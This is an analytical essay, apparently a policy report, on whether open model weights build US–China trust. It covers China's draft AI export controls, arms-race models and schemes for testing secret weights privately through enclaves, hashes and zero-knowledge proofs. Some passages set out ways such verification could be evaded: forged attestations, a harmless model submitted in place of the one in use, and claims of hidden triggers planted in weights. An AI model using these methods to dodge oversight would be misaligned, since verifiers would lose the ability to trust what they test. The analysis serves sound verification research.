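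China's draft export controls prohibit exports of AI that generates and alters malicious code and restrict exports of AI that helps find software vulnerabilities, according to the Xinhua reporters Xie and Huang (2026). Global Times' *China adds 40 technologies in AI, biomedicine and PV for export controls* (2026) reports that the prohibited list also includes the core technology of large models trained on sensitive national data, and of agents that serve national defence, core government work or critical information infrastructure. The draft also restricts exports of models with more than 2 trillion parameters, according to the Chinese business magazine Caixin (2026), and Kimi K3 exceeds that limit.

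The draft treats open-source releases much more gently than other transfers of the same technology:

| How the technology reaches foreigners | Treatment under the draft |
|---|---|
| It is already public through open-source release or academic papers | No control |
| A developer newly releases restricted technology as open source | Automatic licence |
| Foreigners use a restricted model through an API, website, app or online software service | No control |
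| A company installs a restricted model on its own cloud abroad | Automatic licence |
| A company installs a restricted model on other servers abroad | Ordinary export licence |
| The technology is on the prohibited list | No export |

Kimi K3 would therefore stay available, and its successor would need only an automatic licence, which the ministry says is approved more or less immediately once the developer files. Exports that WAICO members need for cooperation would also get easier treatment. The ministry says it wants to support open-source innovation, and the legal exemption in the catalogue reflects that official case for open source.

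The exemption presumably would not let a developer publish a model that contained prohibited technology, since a licence makes sense only for restricted technology. Much would depend on how officials applied this to a general-purpose model that was very good at writing malicious code. If they barred its release, both governments might be glad that nobody could download it, but American testers would have hosted access at most. Models for the armed forces and core government work would also stay out of reach. Few people expected China to publish those, but they are among the systems that American defence planners worry about most.

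Even an automatic licence gives the government a new way to learn of a release before it happens. The ministries introduced temporary registration on the day of the announcement, without waiting for the final catalogue. Until the catalogue takes effect, companies must register before they transfer ownership of a listed technology or license it for use abroad, and must register transfers already under way. They have to give the recipient, destination, intended use and expected price. These requirements suit a contract with one customer much better than an open release, in which anyone may be the recipient. If officials later wanted to stop a release, they could change the terms of the existing procedure instead of creating a new one.

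Yuyuan Tantian announced on 22 October that DeepSeek and MiniMax, another leading AI company, had already registered and completed open-source releases and overseas licensing. MiniMax's registration covers some recent models and some it has not yet released, according to the Chinese financial news agency Cailian Press (2026). An analyst quoted by the agency thought this would reassure foreign customers, who had been unsure whether Chinese models complied with the rules. Before the draft, small companies had to guess where the limits were, and one start-up founder said this had made many of them cautious. Clearer rules will probably help ordinary releases, at least while the licences stay automatic.

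People in China asked whether the draft meant that Beijing was turning away from openness. Yicai (2026) reported Yuyuan Tantian's reply that the list draws a boundary rather than simply restricting exports, and that the ministry had said more about what it would leave alone than about what it would control. The ministry says that most AI technology will remain free to export. ChinaTechNews' *China won't stop its AI from going global* (2026) largely accepts this, and concludes that Beijing is more interested in controlling how the technology spreads than in keeping it at home.

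Foreign coverage has also treated the catalogue as a move in the rivalry with Washington. The ministry replies that it has revised the catalogue regularly since 2001, that other major economies control similar technologies, and that the revision is not aimed at any country. It says it controls malicious code because "non-state actors" could use such tools to attack critical infrastructure. Cui Fan, a trade professor in Beijing, was franker in the Global Times. He said that some countries restrict China's research while forcing it to transfer technology, and that the catalogue helps stop them from "cherry-picking" China's most advanced work. Each explanation is probably true of different items on the list.

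None of these replies commits Beijing to keep publishing. The ministry promises to adjust the catalogue as technology changes, for example by removing items that are no longer advanced, but it can add items or tighten conditions just as easily. As Bostrom points out, sharing calms a race only if competitors can count on it to continue. Xiaomeng Lu of the Eurasia Group, a consultancy, notes in DigiChina's forum that Chinese leaders paid less attention to the safety of the models themselves when China's models lagged, and have more reason to engage with it as the models approach the frontier. As its models improve, Beijing may therefore become more willing to discuss safety with Washington but less willing to let American testers download the best ones.

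The consultation closed on 15 November, and the ministries do not appear to have issued a final catalogue by early December. The temporary registration continues until they do. For foreign testers, the most important question is whether the final catalogue will keep the automatic licence for new open-source releases, and whether the licence will cover models of every size.

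## The case that disclosure can weaken security and speed up the race

China's draft export catalogue restricts AI technology that Beijing thinks rivals could use to China's disadvantage. People who doubt that open weights build trust share this worry. They argue that disclosure can strengthen a rival, and that governments may take more risks once they know how close a competitor is.

### Transparency and security in arms control

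Rival states would usually both save money by limiting their weapons, yet they seldom agree to do so. In *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, Coe and Vaynman (2019) argue that states refuse the inspections such a deal would need because inspectors see too much. Someone who checks a military base for banned missiles also learns how to attack the base. Coe and Vaynman think it is incomplete to explain the lack of deals, as is common, by each state's fear that the other will cheat in secret. A state could prove that it was keeping a deal by letting inspectors go anywhere at any time, and inspectors cost very little compared with weapons.

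In their model, one state can invest secretly in a weapon in each round, at some cost and with some chance of success. A second state watches it and may notice, and is more likely to if the first state allows inspections. For a deal to work, inspectors must be likely enough to catch cheating to deter it. What they learn must also not give the watching state such an advantage that it would rather attack, or arm itself, than keep the deal.

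Suppose that inspections deter cheating only if they would catch it at least 60% of the time, but that inspections thorough enough to catch more than 80% of cheating would reveal so much that the watching state would be tempted to attack. Any scheme that catches between 60% and 80% can then support a deal. If the temptation to attack starts at 50% instead, no scheme can support a deal, although both sides would still be better off with one. If inspections reveal nothing else of military value, some deal is always possible, however tempting it is to cheat.

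Their historical cases include Iraq, which had suspended its banned weapons programmes by 1996 but kept obstructing inspectors, mostly at Saddam Hussein's palaces and at the office in charge of his personal security. The CIA had penetrated earlier inspection teams while the United States was trying to overthrow him, so he had reason to fear inspections even with no weapons to hide. US officials took the obstruction as a sign of guilt. Between the world wars, the great powers agreed to limit large warships, which spies and newspapers could count without inspections. They reached no deal on armies and air forces, partly because Britain did not want inspectors to discover how low its stocks had fallen.

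Commercial secrets, like military ones, can lead a state to reject verification. According to *Governing dual-use technologies* (Wasil, Barnett and colleagues, 2024), the United States rejected a proposed way of verifying the Biological Weapons Convention because it might expose proprietary information. The convention still has no formal inspections, and it took defectors to expose a secret Soviet weapons programme. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) lists the danger to national security among the common objections to limits on military AI.

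The trade-off may not explain every failure to reach a deal. *Obstacles to Renewed Arms Control Negotiations*, from the University of Pennsylvania's Perry World House, argues that two sides must be willing in principle to strike a deal before the problem of sharing information safely arises. If Washington and Beijing are not willing, solving the inspection problem for AI would not produce an agreement. If they become willing, they will face a severe form of the trade-off, since Coe and Vaynman expect limits to be hardest to check on things that are small, quick to make and similar to civilian goods. Their example is cyber weapons, and AI models have all three features.

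### What published weights give away

Publishing a model's weights lets a rival state test whether the model can do something dangerous, but if it can, the rival gains that ability too. Missile inspectors don't get to keep the missiles they check, and inspections can also be designed to protect technical details. When the United States and the Soviet Union banned a class of missiles in 1987, they agreed on a sensor at a factory gate that would show whether a departing missile was of the banned type without revealing technical details of the others.

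A rival can use a published model, train it further, and study it for weaknesses. If banks or armed forces in the developer's country rely on the model, the rival can take its time searching for inputs that make it fail. But a release reveals little about the developer's staff, machines or other projects, because no foreigner has to visit a data centre. The harm to security therefore depends mostly on how valuable the published model is.

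No one can undo a release of model weights. When Russia stopped American inspections under the New START nuclear treaty in 2022, the Americans kept what they had learned, but it slowly went out of date. If a developer stops publishing weights, though, it withholds only its later models, and everyone else can still run the ones already released. In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) compare dangerous weights to a published recipe for a biological weapon, which is "irreversibly proliferated" once it is out. They mainly fear terrorists, who they think are far more likely than a rival superpower to make such a weapon.

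Developers cannot recall published weights, and this is a bigger problem because tests can miss a model's abilities. A model may pass every test before release, and outsiders may later draw out an ability that nobody had found. If the developer only hosted the model, it could then add a filter or withdraw the model.

A developer also cannot bargain with a model it has already published. Stafford and Trager (2022), in *The IAEA Solution*, study a pact in which the leader in a technology race shares some discoveries and the laggard agrees not to pursue one dangerous kind of technology. Such a pact can sometimes hold without outside enforcement, because the leader can stop sharing if the laggard breaks the agreement. Open release gives everyone the reward in advance. A developer could still threaten to withhold later models, but the threat would work only if its rivals wanted them.

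How much a release helps a rival depends on who publishes it. In *Why Open Source?*, Mladenovic, Courville and Gidel (2026) model a race in which each team chooses whether to open its models. A team that does so gets help from the wider community, such as bug fixes and better recruits, but its rivals also gain from what it publishes. Each team cares about its position relative to its strongest competitor, so it opens its models only if the community helps it more than the release helps that competitor.

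Suppose the leading team has made 10 points of progress, the second team 9 and the third team 6. If the third team publishes its weights, gains 1 point from the community and helps the leader gain 0.2, the gap between them shrinks from 4 points to 3.2. If the leader publishes, gains 1 point and helps the second team gain 1.5, its lead shrinks from 1 point to 0.5. Teams that are well behind therefore have good reason to publish, and leaders have good reason not to. This fits the present pattern of Chinese openness and American secrecy.

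The best answer to the complaint that openness gives away capability is that the rival may already have a better model. American testers learn a lot from a strong Chinese model that is somewhat behind their own, while American developers gain little from copying it. This argument weakens as the gap closes, and it applies only to the rival. A model months behind the frontier may still be far ahead of anything a terrorist group or a small hostile state could build.

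In *Red Lines*, a report for the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, Remler (2026) wants to judge Chinese models by what they can do, not by how far they trail American ones. He counts open release among the main ways that risks from Chinese AI reach the United States, because dangerous abilities spread and other countries come to depend on Chinese technology. But he also wants the Commerce Department to assess each advanced Chinese model within 72 hours of its release, and the Energy Department to test such models in secret. Secret testing is much easier when the weights can be downloaded.

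### A race in which knowledge raises the danger

The other objection would hold even if a release gave away no technology. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) presents a simple mathematical model of a race to build the first very powerful AI, and finds that teams can become more dangerous when they know each other's capabilities.

Each team has a capability, a number drawn at random between 0 and some maximum, μ. Each then chooses a safety level, *s*, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety). Precautions slow the work down, so a team's score is its capability minus its safety level, and the team with the highest score wins. The winner's AI works with probability *s* and causes a disaster with probability 1 − *s*. The larger μ is, the more capability decides the race and the less a team can gain by taking fewer precautions.

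A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0, and a rival's success at 1 − *e*, where *e* is the enmity between the teams. At *e* = 0 a team does not mind who wins, and at *e* = 1 it thinks a rival's success is as bad as a disaster. Armstrong and colleagues look for the Nash equilibrium, the set of choices at which no team can do better by changing only its own, under three assumptions about what the teams know.

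If no team knows any team's capability, including its own, all *n* teams choose the same safety level, *s*. Cutting safety by a tiny amount ε raises a team's chance of winning by ε/μ, and winning instead of losing is worth *s* × *e* to it. The cut also adds ε to the risk of disaster in the one race in *n* that the team would have won anyway. The gain and loss balance when *s* = μ/(*en*), so the teams choose that level, or complete safety if the figure is above 1.

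If each team knows only its own capability, *x*, it chooses a safety level of *s* = *x*/(*en* − *e* + 1), again up to a limit of 1, so stronger teams take more precautions. If every team knows every team's capability, the leader's safety level depends only on the gap between the best two teams, and equals that gap divided by *e*, up to 1.

Suppose teams A and B are bitter enemies, with *e* = 1 and μ = 2, and have capabilities of 1.5 and 1.2. If each knows only its own capability, A chooses a safety level of 0.75 and wins, with a 25% risk of disaster. If each also knows the other's, B would rather drop all its precautions than let A win easily. A can then stay ahead only by keeping its safety level no higher than its lead of 0.3, so the risk rises to 70%. But if B's capability is only 0.4, public knowledge makes the race safer. A sees that it is 1.1 ahead and takes every precaution, and the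 risk falls from 25% to zero.

Averaging over all the capabilities that two teams might have, the formulas of Armstrong and colleagues give these risks of disaster:

| Enmity (*e*) | Maximum capability (μ) | Nobody knows anything | Each team knows its own capability | Everyone knows everything |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| 0.5 | 2 | 0% | 19% | 23% |
| 0.5 | 1 | 0% | 56% | 42% |

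The last row shows that the result does not always hold. When enmity is moderate and cutting corners brings a large advantage, teams that know only their own capability are more dangerous than teams that also know their rivals'. Every row is safest when no team knows any team's capability, including its own, but a government can't choose to be ignorant of what its own companies can do, so the realistic comparison is between the last two columns.

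Enmity also matters at least as much as information. In the first row, publishing everyone's capabilities raises the risk from 33% to 42%. If publishing also made the rivals less hostile, the risk would return to 33% once *e* fell to about 0.76, and would keep falling as *e* did. Advocates of openness could fairly reply that building trust is its whole purpose. Armstrong and colleagues recommend building trust and sharing technology to reduce enmity, and note that secrecy can hinder agreements. Sceptics would want evidence that releases reduce hostility enough to offset the added risk.

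The model covers knowledge of a rival's capability, but releasing weights also gives the rival some of that capability. If A's release raised B from 0.4 to 1.2, the risk in the example would rise from zero to 70%. Stafford, Trager and Dafoe (2022) reach a related result in *Safety Not Guaranteed*: when rivals are only moderately hostile or the laggard is weak, the laggard does not use a risky technology unless it catches up with the leader. A leader's release could help it catch up. If B published instead, A would learn that it had time to be careful and would gain little else.

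### When knowledge makes a race safer

In the model of Armstrong and colleagues, the team with the best score always wins. Real research involves luck. Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, keep most of the set-up, with two competing states, but allow the weaker one to win. If *k*₁ and *k*₂ are the two scores, the first state wins with probability

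exp(*mk*₁) / (exp(*mk*₁) + exp(*mk*₂)).

The number *m* measures how decisive a lead is. With a lead of 0.2, a state wins 55% of the time if *m* is 1, 77% if *m* is 6 and 98% if *m* is 20. The earlier model is the case in which *m* is infinite.

Whether public knowledge of capabilities is riskier than private knowledge depends on *m*. In an example with high enmity (0.9), public knowledge is riskier when *m* is above 6 and safer when it is below. If a small lead nearly guarantees victory, two states that learn they are almost equal will both cut corners. If luck matters more, cutting corners gains them little, so they stay fairly careful even when they are close. A weak state that does not know how capable its rival is will still gamble, and public knowledge removes that danger.

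The paper gives one historical illustration for each combination of knowledge and distance:

| | The laggard is far behind | The laggard is close |
|---|---|---|
| **Capabilities are secret** | High risk: the missile race of the 1950s | Low risk: South Africa's nuclear programme |
| **Capabilities are public** | Low risk: states that forgo the bomb under the Non-Proliferation Treaty | High risk: the space race after Sputnik |

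A single case for each cell illustrates the theory but doesn't test it, and some of the cases fit loosely. But the missile race is a serious warning against secrecy. In 1957 Nikita Khrushchev boasted that Soviet factories were turning out missiles "like sausages", and the US Air Force believed that the Soviet Union was far ahead. The Americans built missiles as fast as they could. By 1961 they had 40 and had learned that the Soviet Union had 4. By 1965 they had more than 1,000. Emery-Xu and colleagues think that credible Soviet disclosure might have prevented the race.

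Published weights would have been only partly suited to that job. They are much better evidence than a boast, since a company cannot publish a stronger model than it has. But they show only the minimum that a rival can do. An air force convinced that Moscow had hundreds of missiles would not have changed its mind on seeing four. A strong release can correct an underestimate, as Sputnik did, but the theory predicts more racing in that case. Published weights are worse at correcting an overestimate, which is when knowledge would calm people down.

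Emery-Xu and colleagues expect a race to be decisive, with a high *m*, when states know fairly well how effort turns into progress. In 1939 and 1940, estimates of the uranium needed for a bomb ranged from one pound to 44 tons, and physicists still published their results on fission. By 1942 the estimates had narrowed, and the American government spent heavily on the project. AI looks more like 1942 in this respect, since Hendrycks and colleagues report a correlation of more than 95% between the computing power that goes into a model and its benchmark scores. Emery-Xu and colleagues also think secrecy is safer near the end of a race. When they wrote, most experts put transformative AI decades away, but it looks much closer now, which strengthens the case against disclosure.

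However, leads in AI have not lasted long so far. *Beyond the Binary* (2026) describes open-weight models catching up with closed ones within a few months. If the side that finishes second soon gets most of the same benefits, neither side has much reason to risk everything to finish first. That could change if a lead let one side stay ahead permanently, for example by automating AI research.

Using either model to argue against open weights has a more practical problem. Both compare a world where rivals know each other's capabilities with one where they don't, and Washington and Beijing are already partway between the two. Anyone can compare hosted models on public tests, so American and Chinese officials would know that their companies were close even if nobody published weights. A release only makes that knowledge more precise. Both models also leave out negotiation, although rivals' knowledge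 of each other's capabilities may be what makes an agreement possible.

### Secrecy and national intelligence

If publishing its best weights would do too much harm, a government can keep them secret and spy on its rivals instead. Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, Eric Schmidt, who used to run Google, and Alexandr Wang, then head of the data company Scale AI, build much of their strategy on such spying. They expect rivals to sabotage any state that bids for overwhelming dominance in AI, and call this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction. Rivals would start with espionage and, if necessary, move on to covert tampering, open cyberattacks and finally strikes on data centres. The threat of this escalation should deter each side from making such a bid.

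This kind of deterrence needs good information, and Hendrycks and colleagues think states can get it. Satellites can find large data centres, and a single undiscovered flaw in the iPhone or in Slack, an office messaging program, would be enough to spy on most AI companies. They do not think an American company could keep its weights from a determined superpower. Trying might take years and would drive away the Chinese nationals who make up more than a tenth of the researchers at most American AI companies. They want security good enough to stop terrorists and rogue insiders, and an international ban on publishing the weights of any model as good as an expert virologist.

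If China could steal the best American weights anyway, publishing them would mainly help everyone else, which partly undercuts the objection that open release arms a rival. Chinese scientists could also run their own tests on stolen weights, though they could not be sure that the file was sound. Hendrycks and colleagues suggest that companies might deter thieves by announcing, truthfully or not, that they have planted hidden triggers in their weights.

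But intelligence agencies have a poor record of judging what a rival is hiding. According to Coe and Vaynman, American agencies before the Iraq war relied almost entirely on presumption when they concluded that Iraq was still pursuing banned weapons, because they had come to expect it to hide the evidence. The Air Force made a similar mistake about Soviet missiles, and both errors made the rival look more dangerous than it was. Spying works best on large objects such as warships and missile silos. A satellite can find a data centre but cannot show whether the model inside could help somebody make a virus.

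Spying does not build much trust even when it works. A government that learns from a stolen file that its rival's model is harmless can't easily say so without revealing its source, and the rival may take the theft as the first step towards sabotage. With published weights, both governments can discuss the same results openly. Open weights could also coexist with the ban that Hendrycks and colleagues propose, which would cover only models above a danger threshold. Rivals could still download and test everything below it.

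Hendrycks and colleagues do not want to rely on spies forever either. They want rivals to be open enough about their data centres that nobody attacks one that only serves ordinary customers, and they cite the Open Skies Treaty as a model. They also suggest, more speculatively, that an AI system could inspect a rival's project on site and report only whether it was keeping to agreed limits. If both sides trusted the inspector, it could meet Coe and Vaynman's two requirements without either side handing over its weights.

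## The case for showing weights privately to a trusted verifier

A rival state that downloads a published model can test it thoroughly, but it also gets to keep it. Some researchers therefore propose that developers show their models privately to a trusted verifier, which is a person, body or device that both sides trust to inspect the secret weights and report only an agreed result. The rival would learn whether the model passed a test without getting the weights.

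The side that sets the test also has to keep its questions secret. *Ensuring mutual privacy is necessary for effective external evaluation* (2025) argues that current arrangements for outside testing protect both sides' secrets poorly, especially the evaluator's. Usually either the developer hands over the model or the evaluator hands over the questions.

Private testing also lets a state keep bargaining power that it would lose by publishing the weights, since it can allow one test in return for another and stop if its rival stops.

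### Hashes, enclaves and attestation

Most of these proposals use a hash, a short fingerprint calculated from a file. The common SHA-256 method turns a file of any size into 256 bits, and changing a single weight in a model changes the whole fingerprint. Nobody knows a practical way to make two different files with the same fingerprint, or to reconstruct a model from its fingerprint. A developer can therefore give a rival the hash of its weights without revealing them, and cannot later substitute another model unnoticed. Cryptographers call this a commitment. The hash identifies the file but does not show what the model can do.

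The test can take place in a secure enclave, a sealed part of a processor meant to keep the machine's operator from reading its contents. Whoever runs a computer can normally see everything in its memory, but an enclave encrypts its memory with a key that the chip creates when the enclave starts and destroys when it stops. Chipmakers designed enclaves for commercial customers who wanted to process private data on rented machines.

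Outsiders can check what is running in an enclave through attestation, a signed statement from the hardware. The manufacturer burns secret numbers into each chip, and the chip uses them to make a signing key. The manufacturer also publishes a certificate that lets anyone check the signatures. As the enclave starts, the chip hashes each layer of software and signs the results. *Double Blind Evals* (Trask, Messing and colleagues, 2026) points out that a signed hash is not much use unless outsiders know which software it belongs to. Trask and colleagues want anyone to be able to rebuild the software from public source code and get the same hash. Each user also sends the chip a random number to include in its signature, so that an operator cannot present an old signature as a new one.

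Users still have to trust the chipmaker, because it keeps the lowest layers of software closed and holds the keys behind the certificates. Trask and colleagues say a chipmaker and a cloud company would have to work together to cheat a user. That may be enough for a hospital renting a server, but a state has to consider whether a rival government could order both companies to cooperate.

### A threshold test between two states

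Two hypothetical rival states, Arvia and Belland, have agreed not to release any model that gives much help in making a virus. For each Arvian model, Belland writes 200 laboratory-planning tasks that a program can mark, and keeps them secret. A model fails if it gets 60 or more right. The procedure below simplifies those in Trask and colleagues' work and in *Attestable Audits* (Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues, 2025).

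1. Engineers from both states write the testing program, read every line of it and compute its hash. The program can report only "below 60" or "60 or more".
2. Arvia gives Belland the hash of the model's weights, and Belland gives Arvia the hash of the tasks. Neither side can now change its file without the other noticing.
3. One side starts the enclave. The chip signs a statement containing the program's hash and a new public key that belongs to this enclave alone. Both states check the signature and the hash.
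4. Arvia encrypts the weights so that only this enclave can read them, and sends them in. Belland does the same with its tasks.
5. The program hashes both files and stops if either hash differs from the one its owner gave in step 2. Otherwise it runs the model on the tasks and marks the answers.
6. The enclave sends out a signed statement with the result and the hashes of the model, the tasks and the program. It then erases its memory and shuts down.

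If the model gets 41 tasks right, Belland learns only that it scored below 60, and Arvia learns nothing about the tasks. Schnabl and colleagues would also put the signed statement in a public log, where other countries could see it.

The two states would also have to agree on some rules before the first test. One rule would limit the number of runs, because Belland could find the exact score in eight runs if it could change the threshold each time. Another would set out what happens after a suspicious result, which could arise by chance. A model with a 25% chance of solving each task would get 50 right on average, but it would reach 60 about 6% of the time. Cankaya (2026), in *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification*, warns that an agreement will soon collapse if the verifier treats every technical fault as cheating, but that cheats will feel safe if they can blame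 malfunctions.

Arvia might also suspect that Belland had filled the test with easy questions to make a harmless model fail. To check this, the enclave could run an open-weight model on the same tasks and report that score too. Both states could have studied that model at home, so a surprisingly high score would suggest that the test was too easy.

### The trials so far

OpenMined, a non-profit that makes software for studying data without copying it, has been involved in most of the trials. Its open-source library, PySyft, lets a researcher propose a question remotely, which the model's owner can approve or reject, according to *Enabling External Scrutiny of AI Systems* (2025). In an early project with EleutherAI, a research group, OpenMined used PySyft to let outsiders run tests on a language model's private training data.

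In 2024, OpenMined tried out a joint evaluation with the UK institute and Anthropic. *Secure Enclaves for AI Evaluation*, by Trask, Yesilyurt and colleagues, describes how each side set up a server holding its own file and a fake version in the same format. A researcher wrote the test program using the fakes, and both sides reviewed and approved it. An enclave on a Microsoft cloud machine with an Nvidia H100, a chip widely used for AI, then collected the real files, ran the test, sent the result to the researcher and shut down.

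The process took 28 minutes and 3 seconds, even with everybody on the same call. Moving the files and running the test took 1 minute and 11 seconds, and the rest was spent agreeing on what to run. The files standing in for secrets were GPT-2, an old public model, and five rows of a public biology dataset. The trial was useful evidence that two organisations could follow the procedure, but it did not put any real secrets at risk.

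Schnabl and colleagues, at Cambridge, built a prototype to measure costs. They ran the 8-billion-parameter version of Meta's Llama 3.1 on 500 prompts from each of three public tests, which covered general knowledge, summarising and toxic content. The Amazon enclaves they used worked only with ordinary processors, not graphics chips (GPUs), and had so little memory that the team had to store the weights at lower precision.

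| | Ordinary processor, with enclave | Similar processor, no enclave | GPU, no enclave |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cost of 100,000 tokens (word pieces) | $5.80 | $2.61 | $0.12 |
| Tokens a second | 1.84 | 2.04 | 202 |
| Score on the knowledge test | 51.4% | 52.6% | 58.9% |

The test cost about 2.2 times as much in the enclave as on an ordinary processor, and about 48 times as much as on a GPU. Schnabl and colleagues expect that enclaves on GPUs could cut the overhead to about five times, and Nvidia puts the slowdown on its enclaves below 5%. Cost is therefore unlikely to prevent a government from testing a model that fits on one chip. The lower score is more worrying because lower precision probably explains much of it, so a model could pass a threshold test in the enclave and fail the same test at full precision.

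In 2026, outsiders tested Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite in the first trial with real secrets on both sides. Isaac, Messing and Lum (2026) announced it in August in *Piloting the world's first double-blind AI evaluations*. AVERI, a non-profit institute that evaluates AI, used questions about weapons, cyberattacks and self-harm that no model had processed before. Singapore's AI safety institute ran its own questions on harmful content in Singapore. Both tests ran in an enclave on a single H100 in Google's cloud. According to OpenMined's *PySyft used for first double-blind evaluation of a proprietary, frontier-class AI model*, the evaluators could not see the weights, and Google could not see the questions or the answers.

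Trask and colleagues admit that AVERI still had to take some things on trust. Google's software contains trade secrets, so the plan was to let Google hide parts of the code if those parts used only functions that cannot send data out. But Google could not rewrite all its software to fit the plan, so AVERI could not check some of the code. Outsiders could not reproduce the operating system's build, and Google's own service signed and verified the attestation. If Belland accepted these terms, it would be sending its questions to an Arvian machine running Arvian code that it had not fully read, and relying on an Arvian certificate.

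CAISI signed a research agreement with OpenMined in March 2026 to study how to evaluate AI when the model, the data or the test has to stay confidential, including for reasons of national security (NIST, *CAISI signs CRADA with OpenMined to Enable Secure AI Evaluations*, 2026). NIST expects the work to contribute to voluntary standards, but its announcement gives no results. All the trials so far have been between organisations on good terms, so they provide little evidence of how the method would hold up against a hostile government.

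### Proofs that need no trusted chip

With a zero-knowledge proof, the two states would not have to trust a chipmaker. Such a proof convinces a checker that a calculation is correct without revealing the secret numbers used in it. Arvia could run the model on its own machines and send Belland the answers, along with a proof that they came from the weights behind the agreed hash.

These proofs still slow a model down by several orders of magnitude, which means at least a hundredfold and probably much more, according to the Machine Intelligence Research Institute's *On TEEs for Privacy-Preserving Monitoring in AI Governance*. Researchers have been narrowing the gap for two years, according to *AViD Workshop 2026* (2026), an account of a meeting in May that the research organisation FAR.AI held with the Center for AI Safety. It describes proofs that keep pace with a frontier model as increasingly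 plausible. In *Zero knowledge verification for frontier AI training is possible*, Peigné, Nguyen and Wang (2026) argue that the method can also cover a model's training.

In a capability test, however, this kind of proof protects only the weights. Arvia has to run Belland's questions through the model on its own machines, so Arvia can read them. Belland could write new questions for each test, but Arvia would still learn whatever dangerous knowledge they contained.

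A less demanding way to check the answers is to rerun the model on another computer and compare the results. The results may not match exactly, because a GPU may add the same numbers in a different order and round them differently. Researchers have built a prototype that handles these differences. But the second computer also needs the weights, so the two states would still have to agree on a machine they both trust.

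### Whether a rival could trust the chip

Nvidia, Intel and AMD, which make the leading enclave chips, are all American. To rely on them, Chinese officials would have to believe that Washington could not get the manufacturer's keys, forge an attestation or read a Chinese model out of an enclave. American officials would have similar doubts about a Huawei chip. Cankaya thinks that rival states are unlikely to trust commercial suppliers to keep out foreign governments, "let alone their own governments".

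Schnabl and colleagues suggest running the same test on enclaves from several manufacturers, so that each party can rely on the one it trusts. This makes a false result harder to produce but a leak more likely. If two chips each have an independent 10% chance of a weakness that a rival can exploit, and both have to report the same result, the chance that a rival can fake it falls to 1%. But because the weights are now on both chips, the chance that a rival can read them on at least one rises to 19%.

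Cankaya addresses this by assuming that neither side's chips are safe and securing the site around them. Each state brings computers that it trusts, both sets repeat the calculation, and the two sides compare the results. The computers sit behind guards and sensors with no connection to the outside world, and only a result in an agreed format leaves the site. A chip with a hidden weakness might then hold the other side's secrets but have no way to send them out. As a further defence, Cankaya wants to wipe the machines' memory.

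Enclaves are also open to known attacks, and chipmakers respond by fixing the software and refusing attestations from old versions. Some attacks infer secrets from timing or power use, and others interfere with the chip physically. Most enclaves offer limited protection against skilled attackers with physical access to the hardware, which any state hosting the test would have. Harack (2026), in *AI Verification*, thinks that today's enclaves are probably good enough for commercial models but that it might be foolhardy to rely on them against the United States or China. Clusters add to the danger because the timing of messages between chips can also reveal how a model works.

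Frontier models need clusters of GPUs. An H100 has 80 gigabytes of memory, so a model the size of Kimi K3 (2.8 terabytes) would need at least 35 of them just to hold the weights. Trask and colleagues say their next step is a test across many machines.

Cankaya thinks that neither side can expect perfect security, but that a cheater who wants to stay hidden is easier to deter than an open attacker. If each attempt has a 10% chance of discovery, somebody who tries 20 times has an 88% chance of getting caught. This argument works well against a state that needs to cheat repeatedly, for example by using a forbidden model every day, but less well against a thief, who needs to copy the weights only once. A theft would also be as hard to reverse as publication, although at first only the thief would have the model.

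### Inspectors and neutral hosts

Belland could instead send people to test the model at the developer's site. They would need no enclave, could examine the model's internal activity and could follow up a strange answer in ways that nobody had programmed in advance. But they would have to type their secret questions into Arvian computers. They might also see and remember other valuable things at the site. Harack points out that both sides can check every byte of a program to make sure it passes on only what they have agreed, which they cannot do with a human inspector.

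Private testing is easier within one country. CIO Dive reports that CAISI's agreements with American developers cover tests both before and after release, but Beijing has little reason to rely on the results.

If the machines stood in a neutral country, neither rival would control the building. Harack proposes a highly secure data centre that both sides oversee. A developer would work at home on hardware that records hashes of what it runs, then bring the files to the centre. Agreed programs there would use the hashes to confirm that the files were the originals, then check them against the rules. In *Verification for International AI Governance*, Harack, Trager and colleagues (2025) think such a centre, together with new monitoring hardware, could let states verify compliance with rules about AI in data centres within a few years. They assume that some of the inspected activities will be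 very sensitive.

A single capability test would need much less, since the developer would only have to bring the weights and show that they matched the hash. But even a neutral host might want a copy of a frontier model for itself, and other countries' spies would know where to find one. It would help if guards from both rivals watched each other, and if the host supplied the land and electricity but no computers.

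An international body could run the centre, as the International Atomic Energy Agency runs nuclear inspections, but none does this for AI now. The UN's scientific panel does not test models, and the safety institutes' network started without China. Singapore's institute has more relevant experience than most because it has tested an American company's closed model without seeing the weights. But the test ran on Google's machines, and the institute did not have to protect anything from a rival of the United States.

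### Whether the tested model is the one in use

Arvia could submit a harmless model for testing and give its laboratories a different one. A hash solves part of this problem. In the scheme of Schnabl and colleagues, anyone who later uses the model can receive a signed statement with each answer, linking that answer to the tested weights and their score. *Making AI-Assisted Grant Evaluation Auditable without Exposing the Model* (2026) describes a commercial service, already run by Microsoft, that publishes which versions of the model and its instructions Microsoft has approved. Participants in the AViD workshop thought proving which model is running was practical with current methods and commercially useful. Companies might therefore build much of this system for their own customers.

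But the signed answers show what is running only where somebody has asked for them. Arvia could run an undeclared model in another building, and no enclave would reveal it. Belland would have to track Arvia's chips to rule that out. Published weights have the same weakness, since a company that publishes one model may be hiding a better one.

Relying strictly on hashes also causes problems when developers are honest. If a company makes a small change to a model every week, each version has a new hash and needs a new test, even though it may be almost the same model. A model can also become much more capable without its hash changing, when someone connects it to better tools or gives it more time to work. The states would have to agree which changes need another test and which tools the verifier may use.

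### How far the verifier may go

A simple exam may miss a model's hidden abilities. An enclave could in principle run all the deeper tests that published weights allow, including further training. Trask and colleagues note that evaluators already need direct access to weights for some safety tests, such as reading or changing a model's internal activity. Harack thinks enclaves would make developers more willing to allow such access.

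The verifier would still have to ask permission for each experiment, and the developer might learn from the requests what the verifier suspected. Hiding parts of the program would help, but then the developer would have to trust code it could not fully read. The 2024 trial also gave the researcher a full view of the model's design, which a company would normally keep secret. Trask, Yesilyurt and colleagues have been looking for ways to hide the design.

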